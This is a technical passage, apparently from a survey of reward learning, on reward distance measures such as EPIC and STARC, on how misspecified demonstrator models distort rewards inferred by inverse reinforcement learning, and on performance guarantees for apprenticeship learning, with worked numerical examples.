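Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete in their sense. Soundness fails, for example, when two rewards assign the same large and varied values to impossible transitions, but opposite and tiny values to possible ones. The shared values dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to 0, yet the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. EPIC's own regret bound still holds, because it is proportional to the overall size of the reward, including the rewards for impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should instead be compared with what the agent could have gained.

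Consider two reward functions that are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the action leads to state X and 0.1 if it leads to state Y, and the second swaps these values. Both rank policies by how often they take that action in that state, whatever the dynamics, but EPIC assigns the two rewards a positive distance.

DARD also fails the second test. In an environment where the agent moves around a cycle of three states whatever it does, two reward functions can both be zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are then equally good under both reward functions, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

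Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC not to depend on the dynamics, so that it would remain valid if the agent moved to an environment with different transitions. This partly answers the criticism. In one of their grid examples, two rewards have the same optimal policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends. If it sometimes slips, only one of them makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27. Gleave and colleagues also note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, since in some environments all policies do equally well.

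STARC is therefore the better choice when the developer knows, or can sample from, the dynamics in which the agent will act, even if they differ from the training dynamics. If the future dynamics are unknown, a STARC distance of zero in the training environment may not carry over, because a reward change that is harmless S′-redistribution under the training dynamics may alter the ranking of policies under other dynamics.

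### A share of the range, not an amount

A STARC distance does not determine how much value an agent will lose in absolute terms. The distance between R and 100R is 0, but the same wrong policy loses 100 times as much value under 100R as under R.

The range also depends on how bad the worst policy is. If route C gave the agent a reward of −1,000 per step, its value would be −10,000 and the range would be 10,010. Taking route B instead of A would then lose only 0.005% of the range, so the STARC distance could be tiny even if the agent chose wrongly between the only two sensible routes. A guarantee of losing at most 1% of the range would allow a loss of 100, ten times the value of route A.

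To convert the share into an amount, we multiply it by the range under the true reward, which requires knowing that reward's scale. Rewards inferred from demonstrations have no natural scale, so a relative measure is more meaningful for them, and Skalse and Abate use STARC to judge inverse reinforcement learning.

### Recent extensions and uses

Data usually cover only a small part of the possible transitions, which are combinations of state, action and next state. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves has 40,000 such combinations, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make at most 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how badly this affects EPIC when it is computed from sampled transitions. In an eight-state example, they applied random shaping to the same reward 1,000 times. Shaping should never change a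 reward's canonical form, and with all transitions sampled, the canonical value they tracked didn't vary. With about a third missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

Their own distance, SRRD, adds averages over the states that follow those in the data, which reduces the shaping that missing transitions leave behind. They also tested whether comparing rewards could identify which agent had produced a set of behaviour. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24.

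Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons because it requires value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. VAL does require some of this computation, but only for the value of one fixed policy, which could act at random, so the developer doesn't have to optimise anything.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that all these distances require the true reward. They are therefore most useful in benchmarks. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to score predictions of how far an agent has progressed towards a goal. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to test reward models that judge images against a written goal. Fine-tuning brought these models closer to the true reward in every environment. Because EPIC ignores shaping, this suggests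 that the models became better at representing the task itself, not only at giving helpful hints during training.

If a benchmark's true reward is expensive to evaluate, Gleave and colleagues suggest querying it a limited number of times to build a proxy, then comparing learned rewards with the proxy. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus the proxy's distance from the true reward. Outside benchmarks, developers rarely have a true reward to compare with. For these cases, Gleave and colleagues suggest taking reward models from different methods or data and grouping them by their distances from one another. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at similar rewards.

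*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests four methods that repeatedly revise a reward function and retrain the agent. On ten robot-manipulation tasks and four simulated movement tasks, revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward, and their EPIC distances from it stayed near those of random rewards. EPIC distance also did not predict how well the agents did, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks.

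This doesn't contradict EPIC's regret bound, which is too loose at such large distances to guarantee much. EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, so a reward can be far from the benchmark's and still lead to good behaviour. A small EPIC distance on data with good coverage is evidence that a reward is safe to optimise, but a large one is only weak evidence that it isn't.

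## How does a wrong model of the demonstrator distort the inferred reward?

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm infers a reward from behaviour using a model of the demonstrator, which is never exactly right for people. A slightly wrong model usually leads to a slightly wrong reward if the algorithm chooses from a small family of rewards and the demonstrations single out one of them. But if the algorithm can return any reward function, even a tiny mistake about how the demonstrator discounts the future can make the inferred ranking of policies unreliable. These two results are compatible because they use different measures of error and allow different sets of rewards.

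### Inverting the wrong rule

Skalse and Abate use two functions to describe the problem. The demonstrator's actual rule g turns the true reward R into a policy π = g(R). The algorithm assumes a different rule f and looks for a reward R̂ with f(R̂) = π. More demonstrations improve the estimate of π but don't correct f.

The soft-optimal demonstrator chooses the worse route B about 78% of the time because B has duplicate actions. The odds of B against A are about 3.45 to 1, so an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 infers that B is worth ln(3.45)/10 ≈ 0.12 more than A. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly but puts the routes in the wrong order.

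### A small deviation with a large effect

In that example the two rules predict very different behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine the case where the assumed rule is almost right. They study algorithms that describe a reward by a list of parameters θ, such as the weight on each feature, and pick the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and error in the demonstrator model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities.

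The first result is that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared parameter error is more than half the largest possible. This holds even though the demonstrations are this demonstrator's most probable actions.

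In one example, the agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1−a)^(1−θ). Small numbers earn the most when θ is near 0, and large numbers when θ is near 1. The algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, which is true unless θ is below 0.001. Below that threshold, the demonstrator overweights a tiny interval around one action by a factor of a billion. If this action is close to 1 and is the only demonstration, the algorithm estimates that θ is about 1 when it is really about 0.

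When the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.01. But the demonstrator chooses an action in the interval only about 0.06% of the time, even though the probability density is highest there. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, since the demonstrator has to be biased at exactly the actions that end up in the data.

### A bound that depends on curvature

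Their second result excludes such demonstrators with a condition called strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some c > 0. This must hold for both the true and the assumed model. If there is also a unique best-fitting reward, then on average over sets of demonstrations

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

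where D is the KL divergence under the true reward, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

With plenty of data, the true parameters give the demonstrations an average log-probability under the assumed model that is D below that of a perfect fit, so the best-fitting parameters can improve on it by at most D. If the true parameters are a distance d from the best-fitting ones, their average log-probability is at least cd²/2 lower. Therefore cd²/2 ≤ D.

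In the two-route example, let q be the value of A minus the value of B, and suppose its true value is 0.5. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts that the demonstrator will take A 62% of the time. If the demonstrator actually takes A 70% of the time, the algorithm infers that q = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, an error of 0.35. The divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities is 0.0132. If q is restricted to values between −1 and 1, c is 0.197 and the bound on the error is √(2 × 0.0132/0.197) ≈ 0.37, slightly above the actual error.

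The bound gets much weaker if q can be larger, because a demonstrator who almost never makes a mistake reveals which route is better but very little about how much better it is. The curvature here is p(1−p), where p is the probability of taking A. If q could be as high as 10, the demonstrator might take B only once in 22,000 choices. Then c is 0.000045, and the same divergence allows an error of 24.

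The condition requires, roughly, that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises does not become more attractive again. Some natural behaviour violates this. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where going up from the centre is optimal if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A demonstrator who goes up might have a low θ or a high one, so the likelihood has two peaks, and a slight change in the model can move the best fit from one to the other. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a disastrously wrong reward without noticing.

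*Beyond Imitation* (2025) obtains similar stability by adding a reward penalty whose curvature is at least μ. The reward error is then at most 1/μ times the difference in occupancy between the learned policy and the demonstrator. This error is measured from the reward that the same algorithm would choose after perfect imitation, which may not be the demonstrator's own reward.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

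Hong and colleagues also bound D for two common human biases. The first is a false belief about the dynamics. People underestimate the effect of inertia on projectiles, for example, and overestimate their control over random events. If the demonstrator's beliefs differ from the assumed dynamics by an L1 distance of at most Δ_P, then

D ≤ 2|A|R_max Δ_P/(1−γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The second bias is short-sightedness, in which the demonstrator uses a discount factor γ_d while the algorithm assumes γ_a:

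D ≤ 2|A|R_max |γ_a − γ_d|/((1−γ_a)(1−γ_d))

Both bounds shrink to zero along with the bias, but they are too large to use as estimates. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and γ = 0.98, a Δ_P of 0.01 gives a bound of 750. Assuming a discount factor of 0.98 when the demonstrator uses 0.97 gives a bound of 500. By comparison, the divergence in the two-route example was 0.0132.

### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

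The experiments were more encouraging than these numbers. The first set used three 8 × 4 grids with a goal worth θ = 3 per step, a closer waypoint worth 1, and lava worth 0. The agent stayed at whichever of these it reached first. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance and headed for the goal along dangerous paths, while short-sighted ones preferred the waypoint. The algorithm assumed that the demonstrator had correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.98, and it chose θ from 64 values between 1 and 4. For both biases, the error in θ grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

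The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, as a fraction of the screen's width, and each inference used 10,000 observations. One type of demonstrator misjudged the engines' power, and another was still learning the game. Again, the errors were small when the divergences were small.

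Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then ran the algorithm with different demonstrator models, starting with near-optimal play and gradually mixing in more of the human policy. The inferred position became more accurate as the human share increased.

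These tests show that ordinary biases need not have effects as extreme as those in the constructed example. But in each test the algorithm was given the rest of the correct reward and had to infer only one number, so a wrong model could shift the goal's reward or the pad's position but couldn't add rewards anywhere else. The human policy was also an average over ten people, and a model that fits the average player may be wrong about each individual.

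### Which mistakes leave the ranking intact?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) let the algorithm return any reward function. They ask which mistakes the algorithm can make about the demonstrator and still be guaranteed to return a reward with the right optimal policies, or with the right ranking of all policies.

| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
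|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α only |

For example, suppose that routes A, B and C are worth 10, 9.5 and 0. A demonstrator takes A 90% of the time and otherwise picks B or C at random. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 correctly infers that A is best, but also that B and C are equally good, each worth about 2.9 less than A.

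A wrong β doesn't change the ranking because it only rescales the reward. If the demonstrator has β = 10 and the algorithm assumes β = 1, the algorithm infers that A is worth 5 more than B instead of 0.5, and every other difference is also ten times too large. Villin and colleagues make the same point about soft-optimal demonstrators, though their analysis excludes perfectly deterministic ones.

This protection requires β to be the same in every state. Suppose a demonstrator makes two decisions, each between options that differ in value by 0.5, but pays attention only to the first, so that β is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. An algorithm that assumes β = 10 throughout infers a difference of 0.5 for the first decision but only 0.05 for the second, because it attributes the careless choice to near-indifference between the options.

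The optimality model does worst because many rewards with different rankings share the same optimal policy, so the algorithm can't recover the ranking even when its model is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead uses several demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of the best policy. The method rules out any reward under which a demonstrator would exceed its limit. One of the paper's bounds on the remaining error depends on how close a mixture of the demonstrators' occupancies comes to the optimal occupancy. However, a stated limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

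### Measuring the size of the error

A yes-or-no standard treats a slightly wrong ranking as no better than a reversed one. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate therefore use a STARC distance, scaled so that 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 unrelated rewards. An assumed model f is ε-robust to misspecification with the true model g if four conditions hold:

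1. Whenever f(R̂) = g(R), the distance between R̂ and R is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. The assumed model can produce every policy that the true model can.
4. The two models are not identical.

The first condition is the guarantee itself. The second requires the model f to work when it is correct, which rules out cases where f fails on some behaviour but g happens never to produce it. The third ensures that the algorithm never receives behaviour that is impossible under its own model.

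A Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal model is ε-robust if and only if, for every true reward, the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. The demonstrator must therefore act like a standard demonstrator with slightly different goals. Villin and colleagues make a similar assumption in analysing people who are slightly mistaken about the objective. The condition is hard to check for other mistakes, because any policy that takes every action with positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward, and it may be difficult to tell how far that reward is from the true one.

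### Similar behaviour, opposite rewards

The inferred reward can be far from the true one even if the model's predictions are always close to the demonstrator's behaviour. Skalse and Abate call g a δ-perturbation of f if the policies they produce differ by at most δ for every reward. They prove that a model f tolerates all such perturbations, with an error of at most ε in the inferred reward, exactly when rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart under f.

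No continuous demonstrator model has this property, for any ε below 1 or any positive δ. The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models are both continuous, since a small change in the reward produces a small change in the policy.

The two-route rewards 0.01R and −0.01R show why. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes A 50.125% of the time under 0.01R and 49.875% of the time under −0.01R. A change of a quarter of a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking, and the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum. Sampling error has the same effect, and about 640,000 observed choices are needed to put 50.125% two standard errors away from 50%.

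Despite the maximal distance, an agent that follows the reversed reward loses only 0.005. The loss is also small for the other rewards in the proof, because they are numerically close to each other and the regret bound 2ε_R/(1−γ) therefore limits it.

The theorem still applies if the algorithm excludes tiny rewards by considering only rewards of some fixed overall size. One can take a large reward that consists entirely of potential shaping and add either a small reward or its opposite. The two totals are large and nearly equal, but they rank policies in opposite orders because the shaping doesn't affect the ranking. Again, choosing a policy with the wrong reward loses little value, because the part of the reward that affects the ranking is small.

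Small perturbations to the demonstrator's action probabilities can cause large absolute errors in the inferred rewards of actions that the demonstrator almost never takes. Suppose routes A, B and C are worth 20, 10 and 8, and β = 1. The demonstrator takes B about 0.0045% of the time and C about 0.0006%. If a perturbation swaps these probabilities, the algorithm infers that C is worth 10 and B is worth 8. This does no harm while A is open, but if A closes, the agent takes C instead of B and loses 2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the reward error in terms of the error in the logarithm of the action probabilities, multiplied by the effective horizon and coverage factors. The logarithmic error can be large even when the probabilities change very little.

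### A slightly wrong discount factor

Researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an algorithm's discount factor is often little more than a guess. In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that any error in it removes the guarantee of an exactly correct ranking, but they expected a nearly correct value to give a similar ranking. In 2024, they proved that it might not. A model that is unaffected by potential shaping, as all three standard models are, is not ε-robust to any error in the discount factor for any ε below 0.5, unless actions in the environment have no effect on the next state.

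Their explanation uses an environment with three states, in which the agent goes from start to finish either directly or through a middle state. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, and the detour gives 0 on its first step and 1 on its second. The demonstrator's discount factor is 0.95, so the detour is worth 0.95, and the demonstrator prefers the direct route by 0.05. The algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.90. If it infers the direct reward correctly, it will accept any pair of detour rewards whose discounted sum, at 0.90, is 0.95.

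| Inferred reward, first leg | Inferred reward, second leg | Value of detour at 0.90 | Value of detour at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| −8.05 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.45 |

All three rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, but an agent that uses the third with the correct discount factor of 0.95 takes the detour. The rewards differ by potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.90, which moves reward from one leg to the other. The changes to the two legs cancel at 0.90 but not at 0.95.

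The mismatch is 0.05 times the reward on the second leg, so it is large only if that reward is large. If the algorithm were restricted to rewards between -1 and 1, the detour's value could be off by at most 0.05. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so even a difference of 0.0001 between the discount factors can produce an arbitrarily large error.

An agent that keeps the algorithm's discount factor of 0.90 would take the direct route under all three rewards. More generally, for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, planning with the same assumptions used to infer the reward reproduces the demonstrator's most frequent actions. The danger comes from inferring a reward under one set of assumptions and using it under another.

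### Slightly wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for dynamics. If a model ignores S′-redistribution, it is not ε-robust to any error in the transition probabilities, for any ε below 0.5. Their second example is a grid whose edges wrap around. On normal ground, the agent moves in the direction it chooses. On slippery ground, it moves in that direction or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. The rewards below depend only on the direction of the actual movement:

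| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On slippery ground, choosing "right" earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 on average under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. The averages also match for the other three choices, so a demonstrator on slippery ground behaves the same way under both rewards. On normal ground, the agent never moves diagonally, and the two rewards are opposites.

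Suppose the algorithm wrongly assumes normal ground. It receives the same demonstrations whichever reward is true, so it infers the same R̂. The two rewards are at distance 1 on normal ground, so R̂ must be at least 0.5 from one of them, which gives the 0.5 in the theorem.

This example would not arise if the reward could depend only on the state and the chosen action. Errors in the dynamics would still matter, because shaping would then add γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), which depends on the transition probabilities. A much stricter limit, such as allowing only candidates that reward a single known transition, can remove the problem. No two candidates then differ by shaping, so an error in the discount factor does no harm, but the discount factor doesn't affect the optimal policy in that case anyway.

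### Why the two sets of results do not conflict

The positive and negative theorems make different assumptions:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| Candidate rewards | A family described by θ | Any reward function, unless restricted |
| Identifiability | A single reward fits best | Many rewards may fit equally well |
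| Guarantee | On average over demonstrations | For every reward in the class |

The demonstrator who takes A 49.875% of the time instead of 50.125% fits both. The inferred value difference is −0.005 instead of 0.005, so the parameter error is 0.01. The divergence is 0.0000125, and with c = 0.197 Hong and colleagues' bound allows an error of 0.011. The inference is excellent by this measure, but it reverses the ranking of the actions.

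Parameter distance is more informative when the parameters have a meaningful scale. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the feature vector is never longer than L, then a parameter error of d gives a reward error ε_R of at most Ld. But inferred rewards have no natural scale, and a developer might multiply a weak inferred preference by 100 before combining it with other objectives, which would make the reversed ranking matter.

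The results for short-sighted demonstrators differ because the sets of candidate rewards differ. In Hong and colleagues' grids, only the goal's reward could vary, so the algorithm could not choose a reward like the one in the third row of the detour table. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also gets a positive result by combining a parametric reward with a strong-convexity condition. It infers rewards from people's comparisons in settings where the agent can't see the full state. The bias from inexact dynamics shrinks with the square root of the error in the agent's beliefs about the state.

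Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity should hold. Their own results are limited by a strict standard, under which a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail. They suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones. If the true reward has a 95% chance of being in the set, and the algorithm always chooses a reward from it, any guarantee for the set holds with at least 95% probability. For most realistic tasks, nobody has shown which restrictions would be enough.

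The demonstrator model is hard to learn from the same data as the reward, because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. A demonstrator who takes route A 62% of the time might prefer A and make some mistakes, or might prefer B and usually choose wrongly. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring the simplest combination of reward and model does not resolve this ambiguity. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong ones could cause large reward errors, which shrank as the models improved.

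### Rewards that the features cannot express

A restricted family of rewards helps only if it contains the true one. Many algorithms model the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, and a missing feature can distort the weights of the others. Suppose a traveller values speed at 1 and scenery at 1.5, so a slow, scenic road is worth 0.5 more than a fast, dull one. An algorithm whose only feature is speed can fit the traveller's choices between these roads perfectly by giving speed a weight of −0.5. But this weight implies that the traveller dislikes speed, and a policy that maximizes the inferred reward would choose the slower of two equally scenic roads.

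Even when the features are right, demonstrations may contain too little information about some of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that a robot cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether a person considered a feature unimportant or wasn't paying attention to it. The paper proposes that the robot explain which features remain unclear, so the person can give more demonstrations that address them.

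*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested wrong features in a simulated building with eight zones. A leader agent sets the insulation and airflow, and a follower agent controls the heating and cooling. The leader infers the follower's reward from its behaviour to predict how the follower will respond to changes. The table shows the leader's average return; values closer to zero are better.

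| Features used to infer the follower's reward | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| No terms for interactions between zones, though the true reward has them | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three weights with little influence on behaviour fixed at 1 instead of 8, 3 and 8 | −129.9 |
| Two unnecessary features added | −131.8 |
| Five unnecessary features added | −130.9 |
| No inference: the leader ignores the follower's response | −153.2 |

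The wrong features barely reduced the leader's return, but in this task the return is a poor measure of how accurate the inferred reward is. In one test, three of the weights were badly wrong, and the return hardly changed because those weights had little effect on what the follower did. When Kusaka and colleagues instead fixed the three largest weights at their true values, the return fell to −141.4.

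Another experiment used followers that always reacted 5% to 35% less strongly than the optimal policy. The leader's method assumes an optimal follower, so it fitted the weak reactions by changing the inferred reward. The inferred rewards had a correlation of only 0.70 to 0.82 with the true one, yet the leader's return, −123.3 to −99.7, was better than with an optimal follower. A reward fitted to the demonstrator's mistakes can still help predict its behaviour, even though it misrepresents what the demonstrator wants.

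## How well does the policy learned from demonstrations perform under the true reward?

A policy learned from demonstrations can earn as much true reward as the demonstrator even if the inferred reward is wrong, because a learner with the same occupancy as the demonstrator has the same value under any reward. In practice, learners match the demonstrator's occupancy only in part. The resulting loss is small if the true reward depends on known features and the learner matches the demonstrator's totals for those features. The loss can be much larger if the features omit something that affects the true reward, or if the learner and demonstrator face different dynamics.

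### Matching feature totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For driving, the features might be speed and the distance to the car ahead. Designers can often list such features without knowing how a good driver weighs them.

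A policy's feature totals are the expected discounted sums of its features,

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

Its value is then J_R(π) = w·μ(π), so the value gap between a learned policy π and the demonstrator's policy π_E is

|J_R(π) − J_R(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖₂

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The length of w is at most 1, so if the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its value is also within ε of the demonstrator's. This holds for any such w, so the learner can be trained without identifying w.

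Suppose γ = 0.9, so that each total is at most 10. A fast policy has totals of 9 for speed and 2 for distance, a careful policy has 3 and 10, and the demonstrator has 6 and 6. At the start, the learner picks the fast policy with probability 0.55 or the careful one with probability 0.45, and keeps to it. Its expected totals are 6.3 and 5.6, which are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 from the demonstrator's.

| True weights (speed, distance) | Demonstrator's value | Learner's value |
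|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 5.95 |
| 0, 1 | 6 | 5.6 |

The proof uses only the length of w, so it gives a bound of 0.5, which the gap never reaches. When the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the gap is at most the largest difference in any one feature total, which is 0.4 here. The fast policy might be optimal for a reward that counts only speed, and the careful policy for a reward that counts only distance. Even if both rewards are wrong, the mixture of the two policies would do nearly as well as the demonstrator.

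Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds such mixtures, starting from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most ε. Whatever the true weights are, at least one of the policies is then at most ε worse than the demonstrator. The designers can choose one by inspection, or the algorithm can mix them to match the demonstrator's totals.

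The demonstrator's totals have to come from a sample. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k/(ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With two features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in practice. One of them demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, and the algorithm recognisably copied all five, including hitting as many cars as possible.

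In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The learned policy also stayed in the middle lane, and its average on the collision feature was 0.054, compared with the driver's 0.060. The reward that produced this policy gave collisions a small positive weight, although the driver was indifferent to them. Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so the experiment could compare behaviour but not value.

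### Doing better than the demonstrator

Feature matching keeps the learner from doing much worse or much better than the demonstrator, so a poor demonstrator produces a poor learner. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire showed how to avoid this if the designers know whether each feature is good or bad. The designers reverse the sign of the bad features and can then assume that all the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

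Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy ψ, which may be a mixture, and an opponent chooses the weights that make ψ look worst compared with the demonstrator. The value of the game is

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(π_E)]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least, so v* is the largest gain that the learner can guarantee on every feature at once. It is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value would be the same if the opponent chose first, and a learner that knew the weights could do at least as well as the demonstrator.

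Suppose a less skilful driver has totals of 5 and 5. Feature matching aims for the same totals, but an equal mixture of the fast and careful policies has totals of 6 and 6, so it beats this driver by 1 for any non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the demonstrator already has totals of 6 and 6, and the fast and careful policies and their mixtures are the best trade-offs available, then v* is zero and no policy is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator.

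After enough rounds and demonstrations, the algorithm guarantees a policy with value at least J_R(π_E) + v* − ε. The required number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for feature matching. Syed and Schapire tested both methods on a simulated three-lane highway, using one demonstrator who drove fast and was indifferent to collisions and another who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

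| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-theoretic method, fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-theoretic method, bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

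With the fast demonstrator, the game-theoretic policy still had some collisions. The true reward might count only speed. If so, slowing down to avoid collisions could have made the learner perform worse than the demonstrator.

The improvement comes from the designers' assumptions about the features, so it depends on those assumptions being right. The bad demonstrator wanted to hit cars, so the last policy in the table fails by that demonstrator's standards. If the designers are unsure about a feature, they can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

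### When the reward depends on something else

Both guarantees weaken if the features cannot express the true reward. Suppose that R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s), where the missing part e(s) is never larger than e_max in absolute value. Like any reward error, the missing part changes a policy's value by at most e_max/(1−γ). A learner whose feature totals are within ε of the demonstrator's therefore has

|J_R(π) − J_R(π_E)| ≤ ε + 2e_max/(1−γ)

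Syed and Schapire's guarantee includes the same extra term.

Suppose the true reward also subtracts 0.2 whenever a car drives fast past a school, and no feature records this. The demonstrator never does this. The learner matches the demonstrator's totals for speed and distance but spends 30% of its discounted time driving fast past schools. With γ = 0.9, the learner's value is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6 lower than the demonstrator's, although the feature distance is zero. The bound allows a loss of up to 4.

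Adding a feature for speed near schools would reduce this loss, but more demonstrations would not, because the learner already matches everything it measures. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every state and action, the method can represent any reward, but the number of demonstrations the guarantee requires grows slightly faster than the number of features. In their grid experiments, the algorithm learned from fewer demonstrations when they told it which of 64 features affected the reward.

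### Demonstrations from a different environment

So far, the demonstrator and the learner have faced the same dynamics. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study the case where the dynamics differ, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations given in a different model of car.

The demonstrator follows an optimal policy for the true reward in its own environment. The learner sees how often the demonstrator visits each state, but it knows neither the reward nor the demonstrator's dynamics. It uses maximum causal entropy IRL to pick the most random policy that produces the same state occupancy under the learner's dynamics. The reward depends only on the state, because an action that works well in one environment may work badly in another.

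Let ε_T be the dynamics error between the demonstrator's environment and the learner's, and let |R|max be the largest absolute reward. Viano and colleagues compare the learner's policy π₂ with π₁, the policy it would have learned from an optimal demonstrator in its own environment. Under the learner's dynamics,

|J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂)| ≤ γ|R|max ε_T/(1−γ)²

The proof is short because value depends only on state occupancy:

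1. π₁ has the same occupancy as an optimal policy in the learner's environment, so its value is the best attainable there.
2. π₂ has the same occupancy as the demonstrator, so its value equals the demonstrator's, which is the best attainable in the demonstrator's environment.
3. The gap is therefore the difference between the optimal values of two environments with the same reward. Changing the dynamics changes the value of any fixed policy by at most the bound, as the simulation lemma shows, so it cannot change the best value by more.

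The bound holds for the policy that matches the demonstrator even if the inferred reward is badly distorted, because the argument does not depend on that reward.

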